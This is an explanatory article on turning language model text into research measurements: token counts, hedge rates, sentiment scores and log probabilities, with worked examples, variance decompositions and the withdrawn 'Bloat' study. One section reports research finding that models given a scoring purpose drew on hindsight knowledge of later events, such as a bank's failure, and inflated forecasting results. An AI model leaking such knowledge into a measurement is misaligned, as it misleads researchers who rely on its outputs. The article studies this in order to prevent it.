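# Turning language model text into research data: length, hedging, sentiment and token probabilities as measurements

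## How a piece of model text becomes a number

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Economists, political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists now use this text as research data. They count the words or cautious phrases in an answer, score how positive it sounds, or look up the probability the model assigned to each word. They then use the resulting number as a measure of something they can't count directly, such as a firm's risk or the model's confidence in its answer.

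*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought to computer science the terms social scientists use for this kind of substitution. The construct is what a researcher wants to measure, and the proxy is the observable number used in its place. In one of the paper's examples, the construct is socioeconomic status, which can't be observed directly, and the simplest proxy is income. This proxy would understate the status of an artist with a fortune but hardly any income. Most proxies in this field are surface features, meaning properties that a person or a script can read off a text or its probabilities without judging whether the content is right.

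### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare one is split into pieces. In *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "Mangione" is two tokens and "flugelhorn" is four. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of 75 English words to 100 tokens, but the ratio changes with the model and the language. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. So "length" is ambiguous, and more so with reasoning models, which write intermediate text before the final answer. The token count then includes this text, even though the reader of the answer never sees it.

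Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network computes a raw score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next position. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same prompt can produce a different answer, and a different word count, on each run.

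A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, and at 10 it drops to 0.27, close to an even split among the four words. A program can also use greedy decoding, which skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, so the same model and prompt return the same text every time. Users of many reasoning models cannot set the temperature, as Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan note in *Large Language Models* (2025), so researchers cannot control some of the variation.

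Some companies let users see the probabilities behind an answer, usually as log probabilities. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token. It is zero for a token with a probability of 1 and grows more negative as the token becomes less likely. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, gives the example of a model labeling a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. The label "Neutral" has a log probability of −0.0214, a probability of about 98%, and "Positive" has −4.8219, or less than 1%. Without its minus sign, a log probability is called surprisal. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

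### Four numbers from one answer

Suppose a researcher gives a model a company's annual report and asks how the company will do next year. The model answers, "Profits will probably improve, but weak demand might cause losses."

The word count is ten. A researcher might use it to measure how much the report had to offer on the question, assuming that a model with more to report writes more. But changing OpenAI's "verbosity" setting, which can be low, medium or high, will probably change the word count without changing the report.

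A hedge is an expression that weakens a claim; its opposite is a booster, such as "certainly". The answer has two hedges, "probably" and "might", which makes 20 per 100 words. The natural construct for this rate to measure is the model's confidence in its forecast, but a line in the prompt telling the model to be careful with financial advice could also raise it. In a text this short, one more or one fewer hedge would change the rate by about 10 per 100 words.

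To compute a dictionary sentiment score, the researcher counts the words in the text that are on a list of positive words and those on a list of negative words, subtracts the negative count from the positive count, and divides by the total number of words. Here "improve" is positive and "weak" and "losses" are negative, so the score is (1 − 2) / 10, or −0.10. The researcher might use this score to measure the company's prospects. But an insurer would score low for a different reason, because paying for losses is its business and it writes about them every year. The score also ignores word order. "Weak demand might cause losses, but profits will probably improve" ends more hopefully but has the same sentiment score, hedge rate and word count.

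Word order does matter for the fourth number, the mean log probability. Assume that each word and each of the two punctuation marks takes one token, twelve in all, and that the model gave them these probabilities:

| Probability | Tokens | Log probability of each | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Profits, weak, cause | −2.303 | −6.908 |
| 0.20 | probably, improve, might, losses | −1.609 | −6.438 |
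| 0.40 | will, demand | −0.916 | −1.833 |
| 0.50 | comma | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.80 | but, full stop | −0.223 | −0.446 |

The subtotals add up to −16.32, so the model had about one chance in 12 million of writing exactly this sentence. The probability is low mostly because of the sentence's length. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so even ordinary long texts are improbable. Researchers therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens, which here gives −1.36, equivalent to a typical probability of about 0.26 per token.

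Dong uses an average of this kind as a "confidence" score for a model's answers. The score also depends on word choice. If "Earnings" would have served as well as "Profits", the model divides its probability between the two, and either word scores lower than it would without the other, though the forecast is the same. Averages from two models are not comparable if the models split text into tokens differently, a problem Jurafsky and Martin point out for perplexity, which is closely related to the mean log probability.

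### Instrument, object and stand-in

Whether any of these four numbers is a good measure depends on the model's role in the study. The sentence about profits could come from three different projects.

An economist who wants to know about the company uses the model as an instrument to read or summarise documents that other people wrote. A good number tracks what the documents contain. In *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) require the model's ratings to be accurate, meaning that they agree with an accepted benchmark. They also require what they call directness, meaning that a rating comes from the relevant content of the text. A rating can match the benchmark without being direct if the model relied on its memory of what later happened to the company, or on some cue that usually goes along with the answer.

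Even a direct reading measures only the document, not what its author thinks. Companies and lobby groups write for an audience, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) warn in *Reproducibility is not construct validity* that a prompt asking whether a text mentions AI safety does not necessarily measure how worried its author is.

A computer scientist might have no interest in the company and ask the question only to see how the model behaves. The model's own text is then the object of study, and the hedge rate is a valid measure of confidence if it follows, say, how often the model is right. The effect of the verbosity setting, a nuisance to the economist, may be what the computer scientist wants to investigate.

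In a third project, the model's answer replaces one that a person would have given. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines such simulations as producing data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. The aim is to match what people would say, even when they are wrong. If English people hold a mistaken view of the French, to use one of the paper's examples, a model simulating English respondents has to reproduce the mistake. It should also reproduce the spread of opinion, so a model that gives every simulated respondent the same sensible answer is a poor substitute.

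Other lists divide the roles more finely. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists annotators, judges, synthesis and subjects. All but the subjects are instruments in the sense used here. A study can also combine roles. When a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers, scores the sentence about profits, the judge is the instrument and the model that wrote the sentence is the object.

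### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Construct validity is how well the number reflects the concept it is meant to measure, rather than something correlated with it. A measure can be reliable without having construct validity.

Suppose a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high. A person who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it five times and sees 72.0, 72.1, 71.9, 72.0 and 72.0. The scale is reliable because the readings hardly differ, but they are all wrong. Each reading is x = t + b + e, where t is the true weight, b is the fixed offset of two kilograms, and e is a small random error. Averaging many readings shrinks e towards zero but does not change b.

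With model text, the randomness of sampling is the source of e. A researcher who runs one prompt a hundred times and averages the hedge rates gets a steadier number. Greedy decoding gives perfect agreement between runs without any averaging. Neither method reduces b, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out that a procedure can produce nearly identical judgments on every run while measuring some other feature of the text. Human coders can also agree with one another on the wrong thing, as *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) points out. Reliability is still worth having, because a scale whose readings vary by ten kilograms is no use for a single weighing.

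A constant offset b doesn't affect the difference between two readings. Someone who wants to know whether they have gained weight since March can subtract one reading from the other, and b cancels. Comparisons become unreliable when b differs between the things being compared. A model that hedges too much by the same small amount on every question still has a hedge rate that ranks the questions correctly. But if it hedges too much only on medical questions, because its developers trained it to be careful there, those questions will rank too high.

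Suppose medical questions are also the ones the model most often gets wrong. Across a mixed set of questions, hedging and error will rise together, even if hedged answers to medical questions are no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The subject of the question is then a confounder, a third factor that affects both the proxy and the outcome and so makes them look related. Jacobs and Wallach discuss an example from American health care, where programmes for patients with complex needs often select people by the cost of their care, as a proxy for how much care they need. Access to care confounds this proxy, because if two patients are equally ill, the one who has trouble seeing a doctor has lower costs and so looks healthier by this measure.

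To detect an error of this kind, a researcher needs a baseline, which is an outside standard to test the proxy against. For the bathroom scale it could be a doctor's scale; for text it might be human labels, people's reaction times or stock returns. A baseline helps only if it does not share the proxy's fault. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Scores built on arrest records tend to agree with each other, but they all miss crimes that led to no arrest. Checking one language model's ratings against another's carries a similar risk, since the two may have learned the same tendencies from similar text.

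No single comparison can establish that a measure is valid, and Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree. A good measure should agree with established measures of the same construct and should not correlate too closely with measures of other things. A confidence score that correlates almost perfectly with answer length is probably measuring length.

### Predicting an outcome and measuring a concept

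How much a researcher needs to worry about this depends on the task. Ludwig and colleagues distinguish prediction problems from estimation problems. In a prediction problem, the researcher uses text to forecast something observable, such as a stock return or, given a bill's description, whether the bill will pass Congress. In an estimation problem, the researcher measures a concept the text expresses, as a careful expert reader would label it, to relate it to something else. For example, a researcher might label bills by policy topic to see which party sponsors which topics.

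An investor who sells whenever the sentiment score falls below zero needs low scores to come before low returns in companies and months not used to build the rule. As long as that pattern lasts, the investor doesn't need to know whether −0.10 reflects pessimism or just the vocabulary of insurers. That vocabulary is a serious problem for an economist who writes that pessimistic firms hire fewer people, because the claim is about pessimism itself. Even a valid measure of pessimism could fail to forecast returns if other investors had read the same report and already sold.

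The two jobs also need different safeguards. For prediction, Ludwig and colleagues require that there be no leakage between the model's training data and the test. A model trained on text from 2025 may "forecast" 2024 returns by drawing on text that already reports them. This is look-ahead leakage, the use of information from after the date of the forecast. For estimation, they require gold labels, which are trusted measurements of a sample of the texts, usually made by trained people. The researcher can use these labels to correct the analysis for the proxy's errors. Ludwig and colleagues also count the use of stand-ins as estimation. In that case, the gold labels are answers from a small group of real respondents, which simulated answers can supplement but not fully replace.

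Forecasts can still be evidence of what a number means if the researcher chooses the outcome for a reason. Jacobs and Wallach call this predictive validity, meaning that a measure should predict things that theory ties to the construct and that did not go into the measure, as a person's height should help predict their weight. If the sentiment score captures pessimism, companies with low scores should be slower to hire or build new plants in the following year. Forecasting an outcome that theory does not tie to pessimism would be much weaker evidence that the score measures pessimism.

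## Stating what the number should mean and fixing how the text is produced

A prediction about hiring is good evidence about a pessimism score only if the researcher made it before looking at the hiring data. A researcher who interprets a count only after seeing it can nearly always find a construct that fits. Before counting, researchers therefore need to write down what the number should mean and fix the conditions under which the model generates text.

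### The construct statement

A construct statement has four parts. Suppose a researcher wants to use the hedge rate to study how confident a model is in its profit forecasts:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Construct | The model's confidence in its forecast of next year's profits |
| Why the feature should move with it | People hedge claims they are unsure of, and the model learned to write from their text |
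| What else moves the feature | Instructions to be careful, the industry, hedges that the model copies from the annual report |
| A result that would show the proxy wrong | Within one industry and with one prompt, heavily hedged forecasts are wrong no more often than unhedged ones |

The last entry takes the most thought because it has to describe something that could really happen. "Hedging will be related to confidence" is too vague, since almost any data would fit it. The researcher also needs to decide how to handle each influence in the third entry. In this example, they could keep the instructions the same throughout, compare companies only within an industry, and drop hedges that appear word for word in the report.

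Researchers often skip this step and assume that a text-based measure captures what they want to study, for example when they use the length of a model's answer to measure how much a company disclosed. *Measurement in the Age of AI* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) attributes this habit to a time when new measures were expensive to build, so researchers took an existing proxy and put their effort into justifying it, without comparing it with alternatives.

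Language models make it easy to measure the same thing in many ways. A researcher with four lists of hedges and five prompts has twenty hedge rates to choose from, and may choose the one that gives the hoped-for result. Dell and Rambachan compare this to the 1990s, when personal computers let economists run thousands of regressions and they had to ask which ones to believe. Dell and Rambachan want theory to guide the choice by setting out what the construct should predict, what it should differ from and where it should be stable. In their example, a measure of trust should capture the kind of trust the research question is about, and should not simply follow income or the quality of institutions.

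### Grain calibration

A justification written in advance isn't evidence that the model applied the theory behind a measure. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) makes this criticism of ValiText, a framework for validating text measures. A researcher could complete its seven steps for grounding a measure in theory, which include a literature review and a codebook, without any such evidence. Agreement with human coders doesn't supply it either.

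Pita's alternative is grain calibration, which breaks a construct into questions small enough for a model to answer reliably from the words on the page. One example is "care", one of the kinds of moral concern in a psychological theory called moral foundations theory. A clinical report of an injury is full of words for suffering but expresses no moral concern, so vocabulary alone can't settle the matter. The researcher instead puts three yes-or-no questions, which Pita calls clauses:

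- Does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability?
- Is the welfare of a sentient being at stake, as opposed to a merely negative feeling?
- Does the writer take an evaluative stance toward the suffering?

The model must also quote the words that justify each answer, and the researcher combines the answers into a code using an explicit rule. In this version, the rule is a statistical model, fitted to human codes, that gives each clause a weight. If the clause about stance gets a weight near zero, the codes barely depend on something the theory treats as essential, so the researcher rewrites the clauses and fits the rule again.

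That paper has no data of its own. Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tried the method on another moral concern, authority, using 748 Reddit texts translated into European Portuguese. This time Pita fixed the rule in advance and gave it no weights. A text counts as expressing authority if it refers to an authority or the social order and either takes a stance on obedience or judges how a power-holder behaves. It also counts if it takes a position on hierarchy or tradition as values. Three further clauses flag neighbouring moral concerns but are not part of the rule.

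Each model coded the texts twice, once with the whole codebook in one prompt and once clause by clause. Pita scored both versions against human codes with F1, which penalises false positives and misses and equals 1 for a perfect match. The difference between the two scores is the "recovery gap".

| Model | Language of instructions | F1, single prompt | F1, clauses and rule | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
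| GPT-OSS-120B | English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| AMALIA-9B | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA-9B | English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |

AMALIA, Portugal's publicly funded model, comes within six points of models eight to thirteen times its size when given a single prompt in Portuguese. The clauses recover only about half of that performance. Pita concludes that the rest probably comes from surface cues, such as moral outrage in a text that happens to mention a president. A panel of language-model readers attributed 36 of 46 false positives to such cues, although its first two readings of each text agreed only 63% of the time and a third reading settled the disagreements.

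Part of the gap may also arise because AMALIA, a small model, handles the separate questions badly. It detected an authority or the social order in only 17.9% of the texts, although half of them were candidates for the code. A small model with this weakness will show a large gap however it answers the single prompt. Pita acknowledges that a small gap is also limited evidence, because it shows that a model can reach the right codes through the theory's clauses but not whether it does so when given the whole codebook at once. It may be safest to use the clause version as the measure whenever it scores nearly as well as the single prompt.

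Grain calibration needs a theory that specifies the parts of the construct, and if that theory is wrong, even a careful measurement captures the wrong thing. Pita considers the method unnecessary for plain positive-or-negative sentiment. A researcher could still borrow the idea for counts by counting a hedge only if it applies to a forecast in the same sentence.

### Conditions that change the text

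A prompt is part of the measuring instrument. Pita cites a study in which a model labelled texts as expressing authority 96% more often than human coders did. After the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, the model applied that label to the same texts 38% less often than the coders did.

A model's name may not identify exactly which model was used, because providers can redirect the name to a newer version. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) finds this problem in MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which GPT-4 grades other models. The MT-Bench code does not specify a version of GPT-4, so scores from different months may come from different versions.

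Greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of zero, is repeatable in principle, but in practice the same prompt can produce different text on different computers. Rounding differences can change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities is chosen, and every later token may then change. Messing cites work in which such differences changed results by up to nine percentage points. Greedy decoding also doesn't show how close the choice was, while repeated draws at a higher temperature would.

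The output cap is the maximum number of tokens the model may write. Messing set it at 16, which is enough for a single number or letter. In a study of length, a low cap hides differences between long answers. With a cap of 200 tokens, answers that would have run to 250 and 600 tokens both count as 200. With reasoning models, the cap often also covers the intermediate text, so the model may run out of tokens before it answers. In Pita's study, GPT-OSS gave no usable answer in 142 of 8,228 calls because its reasoning ran too long, and Pita scored these as "no". At 1.7% of calls this matters little, but a higher failure rate on difficult texts would bias the results.

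Some reasoning models also have an effort setting that controls how much they write before answering. Messing cites a test in which changing this setting for the judge models changed how they ranked the systems they graded. Agreement between the rankings was 0.38, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Researchers also need to decide whether to split long documents. Suppose a model writes summaries of about 150 words whatever the length of the input. A 200-page report gives 150 words if the researcher submits it whole and 1,500 if the researcher splits it into ten pieces and adds the counts. If long reports are split into more pieces than short ones, total summary length will increase with report length even when the extra pages add no new information. Splitting can also separate a forecast from the warning that qualifies it. Researchers need to use the same piece size, overlap and rule for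 combining results for every document.

### Keeping the purpose out of the prompt

The prompt should define the construct but leave out how the researcher plans to use the number. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) tested this with transcripts of earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with investors. GPT-4o-mini scored the business sentiment of S&P 500 companies from −1 to 1 for each month from 2022 to 2024. It was given two prompts, identical except that one included a sentence stating that the score would later help predict that month's stock returns.

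They then calculated the return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores each month and selling the fifth with the lowest. The model's training data ended on October 1, 2023, and the extra sentence made a difference only before that date:

| Average monthly return | Purpose hidden | Purpose revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training data ended | 1.07% | 1.55% |
| After the training data ended | 2.24% | 2.27% |

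The extra sentence more likely led the model to draw on what it already knew about later events than to read transcripts more carefully. An advantage from more careful reading should have lasted. In a regression, the change in the advantage between the two periods was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Google's Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern, as did scores for competitive pressure that the researchers used to predict earnings.

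Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5, a reasoning model, to score First Republic Bank for April 2023. It gave 0.3 when they hid the purpose and −0.55 when they revealed it. In the second case, the leak was visible in its reasoning trace, which mentioned the bank's failure on May 1, after the month being scored.

Leaving out the extra sentence is not enough if the model can guess the purpose. When the conversation already contained a question about whether sentiment predicts returns, the effect was about as large as with the explicit sentence. An instruction to check for hindsight and correct for it reduced the effect by roughly 45%. A researcher should therefore start a new session for every document, with no stored memory. Look-ahead leakage is still possible, since even the prompt that hid the purpose gave the company's stock symbol and the date.

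### Measuring what the remaining choices contribute

Many prompts would still be reasonable after all this, and the results of a study that uses only one of them depend on that choice to some unknown degree. Messing estimates the degree by running every combination of several prompts, models and temperatures repeatedly, then using a statistical model to divide the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) among these sources.

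For the safety test, Messing took 141 answers to risky requests and had three judge models label each one safe or unsafe, using five prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight draws per combination. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. Messing did the same for multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and for the political leaning of 150 texts. The judges measured political leaning in two ways, by rating texts from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two texts.

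| Share of variance (%) | Safety | Exam questions | Leaning, rated 1–5 | Leaning, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 18 | 43 | 72 | 13 |
| Models disagreeing about particular items | 44 | 21 | 13 | 30 |
| Repeated draws | 28 | 20 | 9 | 31 |
| Wordings affecting particular items differently | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The overall effect of wording (a shift common to all items) was under 1% for exam questions and for rated leaning. In the safety test, adding five more draws would reduce the variance of the average score by less than 0.1%, while doubling the number of items would reduce it by 39%. Using a single judge would roughly double that variance. The two columns for political leaning differ so much that results from one scoring method are a poor guide to results from another.

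Wording may matter more in other cases, and Messing treats the estimates as a lower bound because the five prompts were paraphrases written by a language model. The estimates also cover labels and ratings, so they provide little evidence about the length or hedging of a long answer.

The choice of prompt, judge and temperature can make results misleading even when it accounts for only a small share of the variance, because collecting more documents does not shrink a shift that affects them all. Messing simulated sizeable effects of these settings and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from a single combination of them. The intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% of the time with 2,000, because the larger sample narrowed the interval without correcting the shift.

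### When another draw helps less than another prompt

Suppose a researcher wants the average hedge rate of a model's answers about companies in one industry. The following variances are invented, in squared hedges per 100 words:

- D = 4, for differences between documents
- P = 0.25, for shifts that a prompt causes in all documents
- I = 1, for effects of a prompt on particular documents
- E = 4, for differences between draws

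With N documents, V prompts and R draws per prompt, Messing's formula for one model at a fixed temperature, without the terms for temperature, is:

variance of the average = D/N + P/V + I/(N × V) + E/(N × V × R)

The researcher starts with 100 documents, one prompt and one draw, and can afford ten times as many calls.

| Design | Calls | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 documents, 1 prompt, 1 draw | 100 | 0.340 | 0.58 |
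| 100 documents, 1 prompt, 10 draws | 1,000 | 0.304 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 documents, 1 prompt, 1 draw | 1,000 | 0.259 | 0.51 |
| 100 documents, 10 prompts, 1 draw | 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.26 |

Using ten prompts cuts the standard error by more than half, while taking ten draws hardly changes it, even though the variance between draws is sixteen times the variance between prompts (4 against 0.25). The randomness of the draws already averages out over 100 documents. A prompt shifts every document by the same amount, so only using more prompts can average that shift out, and even unlimited draws would leave the variance at 0.30.

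Extra draws help more when comparing two particular documents. Both documents get the same prompts, so P cancels out of the difference between their scores. The variance of that difference is 2 × (I/V + E/(V × R)), which is 10 with one prompt and one draw. Ten draws from one prompt reduce it to 2.8, and one draw from each of ten prompts reduces it to 1.0.

By this formula, using a call on a new prompt is never worse than using it on another draw, and the two are equal if P and I are both zero. But the prompts have to ask the same question. Replacing "How will the company do?" with "What are the company's risks?" would change the construct.

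To find the real variances, Messing suggests a pilot with 30 items, two prompts and three draws per prompt. These 180 calls cost less than a dollar and are enough to identify the largest source of variance. Three prompts and five draws give usable estimates. In a check on the political-leaning data, a somewhat larger pilot ranked the main sources correctly but underestimated the variance of the average rating by about a quarter.

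### Repeated draws as noisy readings

Repeated draws of a yes-or-no label can be used to estimate the language model's error rates, as well as to steady an average. *From Stochasticity to Signal* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) treats the true label as a hidden state and each draw as an imperfect reading of it. In its example, a language model reads transcripts of customer calls and labels each caller satisfied or dissatisfied. A statistical model uses the pattern of agreement among the draws, across many transcripts, to estimate the share of dissatisfied callers and the language model's false positive and false negative rates. It then calculates the probability that each caller was dissatisfied.

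When a label is rare, it can win a majority vote and still probably be wrong. Suppose that 15% of callers are dissatisfied, and that the language model wrongly labels 15% of satisfied callers and 10% of dissatisfied ones. Three of five draws give the label "dissatisfied". That result has a probability of 0.073 for a dissatisfied caller and 0.024 for a satisfied one. Because satisfied callers are much more common, the chance that this caller was dissatisfied is (0.15 × 0.073) / (0.15 × 0.073 + 0.85 × 0.024), or about 35%.

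Zhang and Martinez tested the method on simulated data with those same error rates. With five draws per call, their estimates correlated at 0.96 with the true labels, compared with 0.92 for majority vote and 0.58 for their method with a single draw. In a second simulation, where some calls were harder to label than others, ten draws gave correlations of 0.73 for the basic method and 0.66 for majority vote. An extended version that used a difficulty score for each call reached 0.80. They also estimated the effect of a change in customer service, and going from five draws to ten did not always improve that estimate.

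The basic method assumes that errors are independent across draws, given the true label, but real models may violate this assumption. If a model labels a sarcastic "thanks a lot" as sincere every time, five draws will agree and the method will report near certainty. This weakens the case for Zhang and Martinez's proposal to use repeated draws in place of gold labels where such labels are hard to get.

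### Settings to report

*GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist with 14 core items by Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), covers most of what a reader needs to repeat a measurement in the behavioural and social sciences. Its first item is the model's purpose in the study, such as object of research or evaluator. According to the copy of the checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), researchers who use several models for different purposes should fill in the relevant parts separately for each. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) also recommends stating early in the paper what the study is trying to infer, and showing that the model carried out the task.

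For counts and probabilities, the record should include these settings:

| Part of the procedure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, means of access, dates of the calls |
| Prompt | Full text of every wording, any system instructions, how the researcher produced the variants |
| Session | Whether each request started fresh or carried earlier conversation |
| Sampling | Temperature, any limit on which tokens the program may draw, random seed, number of draws |
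| Output | Token cap, reasoning effort, verbosity, treatment of failed or cut-off answers |
| Input | Size and overlap of the pieces, rule for combining results |
| Counting | The script, the word lists, whether the count includes reasoning text |

Researchers should also record the settings they did not change. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that its requests included no system message or conversation history, and warns that the model names it used may later point to different versions.

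In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) advises putting all the materials in one public repository so that other teams can run the same procedure on other models and later versions. The repository should also include the raw answers, so that others can still recount the hedges if the provider withdraws the model and nobody can generate the text again.

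## Output length as a measure of information in company documents

Company reports keep getting longer, and regulators worry that padding hides what investors need to know. If a language model can condense a long report into a few pages, the length of its summary might show how much useful information the report contains. In 2023, Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev, of the University of Chicago's business school, built two measures on this idea. Both count the words in summaries written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind the original ChatGPT. The researchers took a short summary of a report as a sign of padding, and a long summary of a company's risks as a sign of heavy exposure to them.

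### Bloat

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, define the "Bloat" of a document as

Bloat = (n − n*) / n

where n is the number of words in the document and n* is the number in the model's summary. A 10,000-word document with a 3,000-word summary has a Bloat of (10,000 − 3,000) / 10,000, or 0.70. The construct is the share of the document that is redundant or irrelevant.

They applied the measure to transcripts of earnings calls and to the section of the annual report in which managers explain the year's results. They instructed GPT-3.5 to use only the information in the text and not to restrict the summary's length. The model could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, including its own output, so they cut each document into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens and joined the summaries of the pieces. The management sections averaged 17,901 words and their summaries 3,779, or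 about 21% as many. Summaries of calls were about 30% as long as the transcripts.

The argument for the formula assumes an investor with limited attention. Each message in a document has a relevance score s between 0 and 1. Reading it brings a benefit that grows with s and a loss that grows with 1 − s, the irrelevant part. In the simplest version, the net gain from reading one more message is s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, so the investor should read only the messages with a score above one half.

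Suppose a document has ten messages with scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first four are worth reading and bring a total gain of 2.6. Adding the fifth would reduce the total to 2.4, so the ideal summary has four of the ten messages, and Bloat is 0.6. A document with more low-scoring messages would have a higher Bloat.

This argument defines an ideal length, but Kim and colleagues also need GPT-3.5's summaries to have that length. For this they rely on attention, which a language model uses to weigh how much each word matters for interpreting the others. The weights form a table with one row and one column per word, and Kim and colleagues suggest averaging a word's row to get its relevance score. But the weights in every row add up to one, so the average is 1/n for every word and cannot rank them. Averaging the columns, which hold the weight each word receives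 from the others, would at least give different scores.

The model writes a summary by producing text until it generates a token that marks the end. Even with better scores, this process would not involve keeping the words above a cutoff or comparing an investor's benefit with an investor's cost. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the best length varies because some investors want more detail than others. In practice, n* is the length at which this model stops given this prompt.

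### The Disney call

The best-known example of Bloat is Disney's earnings call of November 2022. Disney had just published disappointing results, and its share price had fallen by about 10%. Its chief executive, Bob Chapek, spent much of the call on other subjects, including a family visit to Disneyland and a Halloween event called the Oogie Boogie Bash. Commentators called his performance "bizarre" and "delusional", and Disney dismissed him less than two weeks later.

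Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise every Disney call since 2015. Bloat was fairly steady until this call, when it rose to its highest level. The summary reduced nearly two paragraphs about celebrations to one short sentence but still mentioned the losses in Disney's streaming business. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it contained nothing about the scandal. But this is only one call, and the researchers picked it because it was notorious for irrelevant talk.

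Because they had set the temperature at 0.5, they also summarised each Disney call 50 times to check whether the result depended on random variation between runs. The mean Bloat was 0.702 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the November 2022 call had the highest Bloat in every trial. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between calls rather than between runs, was 0.97, which is excellent reliability by the usual standards.

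### The withdrawal

The paper's main claims were that share prices absorb information more slowly when a company's disclosures are bloated, and that some investors then know much more than others. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) repeated these claims as findings.

A March 2025 version of the paper carried a notice that the researchers were re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions. The paper was withdrawn in October 2025, after one co-author's independent replication did not support the findings. Its market results are therefore not evidence that Bloat measures padding, or that padding harms investors. Its other figures, such as the average lengths, come from the same data and are useful here only to show how the measure works.

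The measure was highly repeatable across the 50 runs, but those runs varied only the random draw. They could not show whether summary length tracks padding, or whether another researcher starting from the same documents would get the same market results. Testing the second requires someone to rebuild the whole analysis, as the co-author did.

The withdrawal leaves Bloat without a successful test, though it does not prove that the idea behind the measure is wrong. There are still good reasons to expect problems.

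### What else determines the length of a summary

Cutting documents into pieces is a problem because a model that tends to write summaries of a certain length writes more in total when there are more pieces. The average management section has about 23,900 tokens, so it is cut into at least twelve pieces, each with a summary of about 315 words. If the model wrote that much about every piece, all long documents would have a Bloat of about 0.79, whether or not they were padded, and doubling the piece size would raise it to 0.89.

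The Disney summary shows that GPT-3.5 was not this rigid. But even a mild tendency toward a usual length would weaken the connection between Bloat and padding.

A simple experiment could measure how much irrelevant text lengthens a model's summary. The researcher adds 2,500 words of irrelevant text to a 10,000-word document that has a 3,000-word summary. If the addition has no effect, the summary stays at 3,000 words and Bloat rises from 0.70 to 0.76. If the summary grows in proportion to the document, it reaches 3,750 words and Bloat stays at 0.70. Repeating this with different amounts of padding would test the measure without stock market data.

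Length also depends on which model writes the summary. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, had five models summarise more than 35,000 abstracts of scientific papers, mostly in biology and medicine. As a guide, the models received the word counts of very short summaries that researchers had written of the same papers. The abstracts averaged 192 words. The last column below gives Bloat, calculated from the average lengths.

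| Writer | Mean length in words | Standard deviation | Implied Bloat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 25 | 11 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 11 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 765 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 158 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 1,799 | 0.20 |

The huge standard deviations for Qwen3 and Llama 4 come from answers in which the model repeated itself at great length, so their averages are poor estimates of a typical summary's length. Gemma 3 and gpt-oss had less of this problem, so comparing them is more informative. Given the same abstracts and target lengths, gpt-oss wrote more than twice as much as Gemma 3.

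Runaway repetition lengthens the summaries of only some documents, so it can change how the documents rank, whereas lengthening every summary by the same factor would not. A researcher who uses length should at least look at the longest outputs before calculating anything.

### Risk as a share of the transcript

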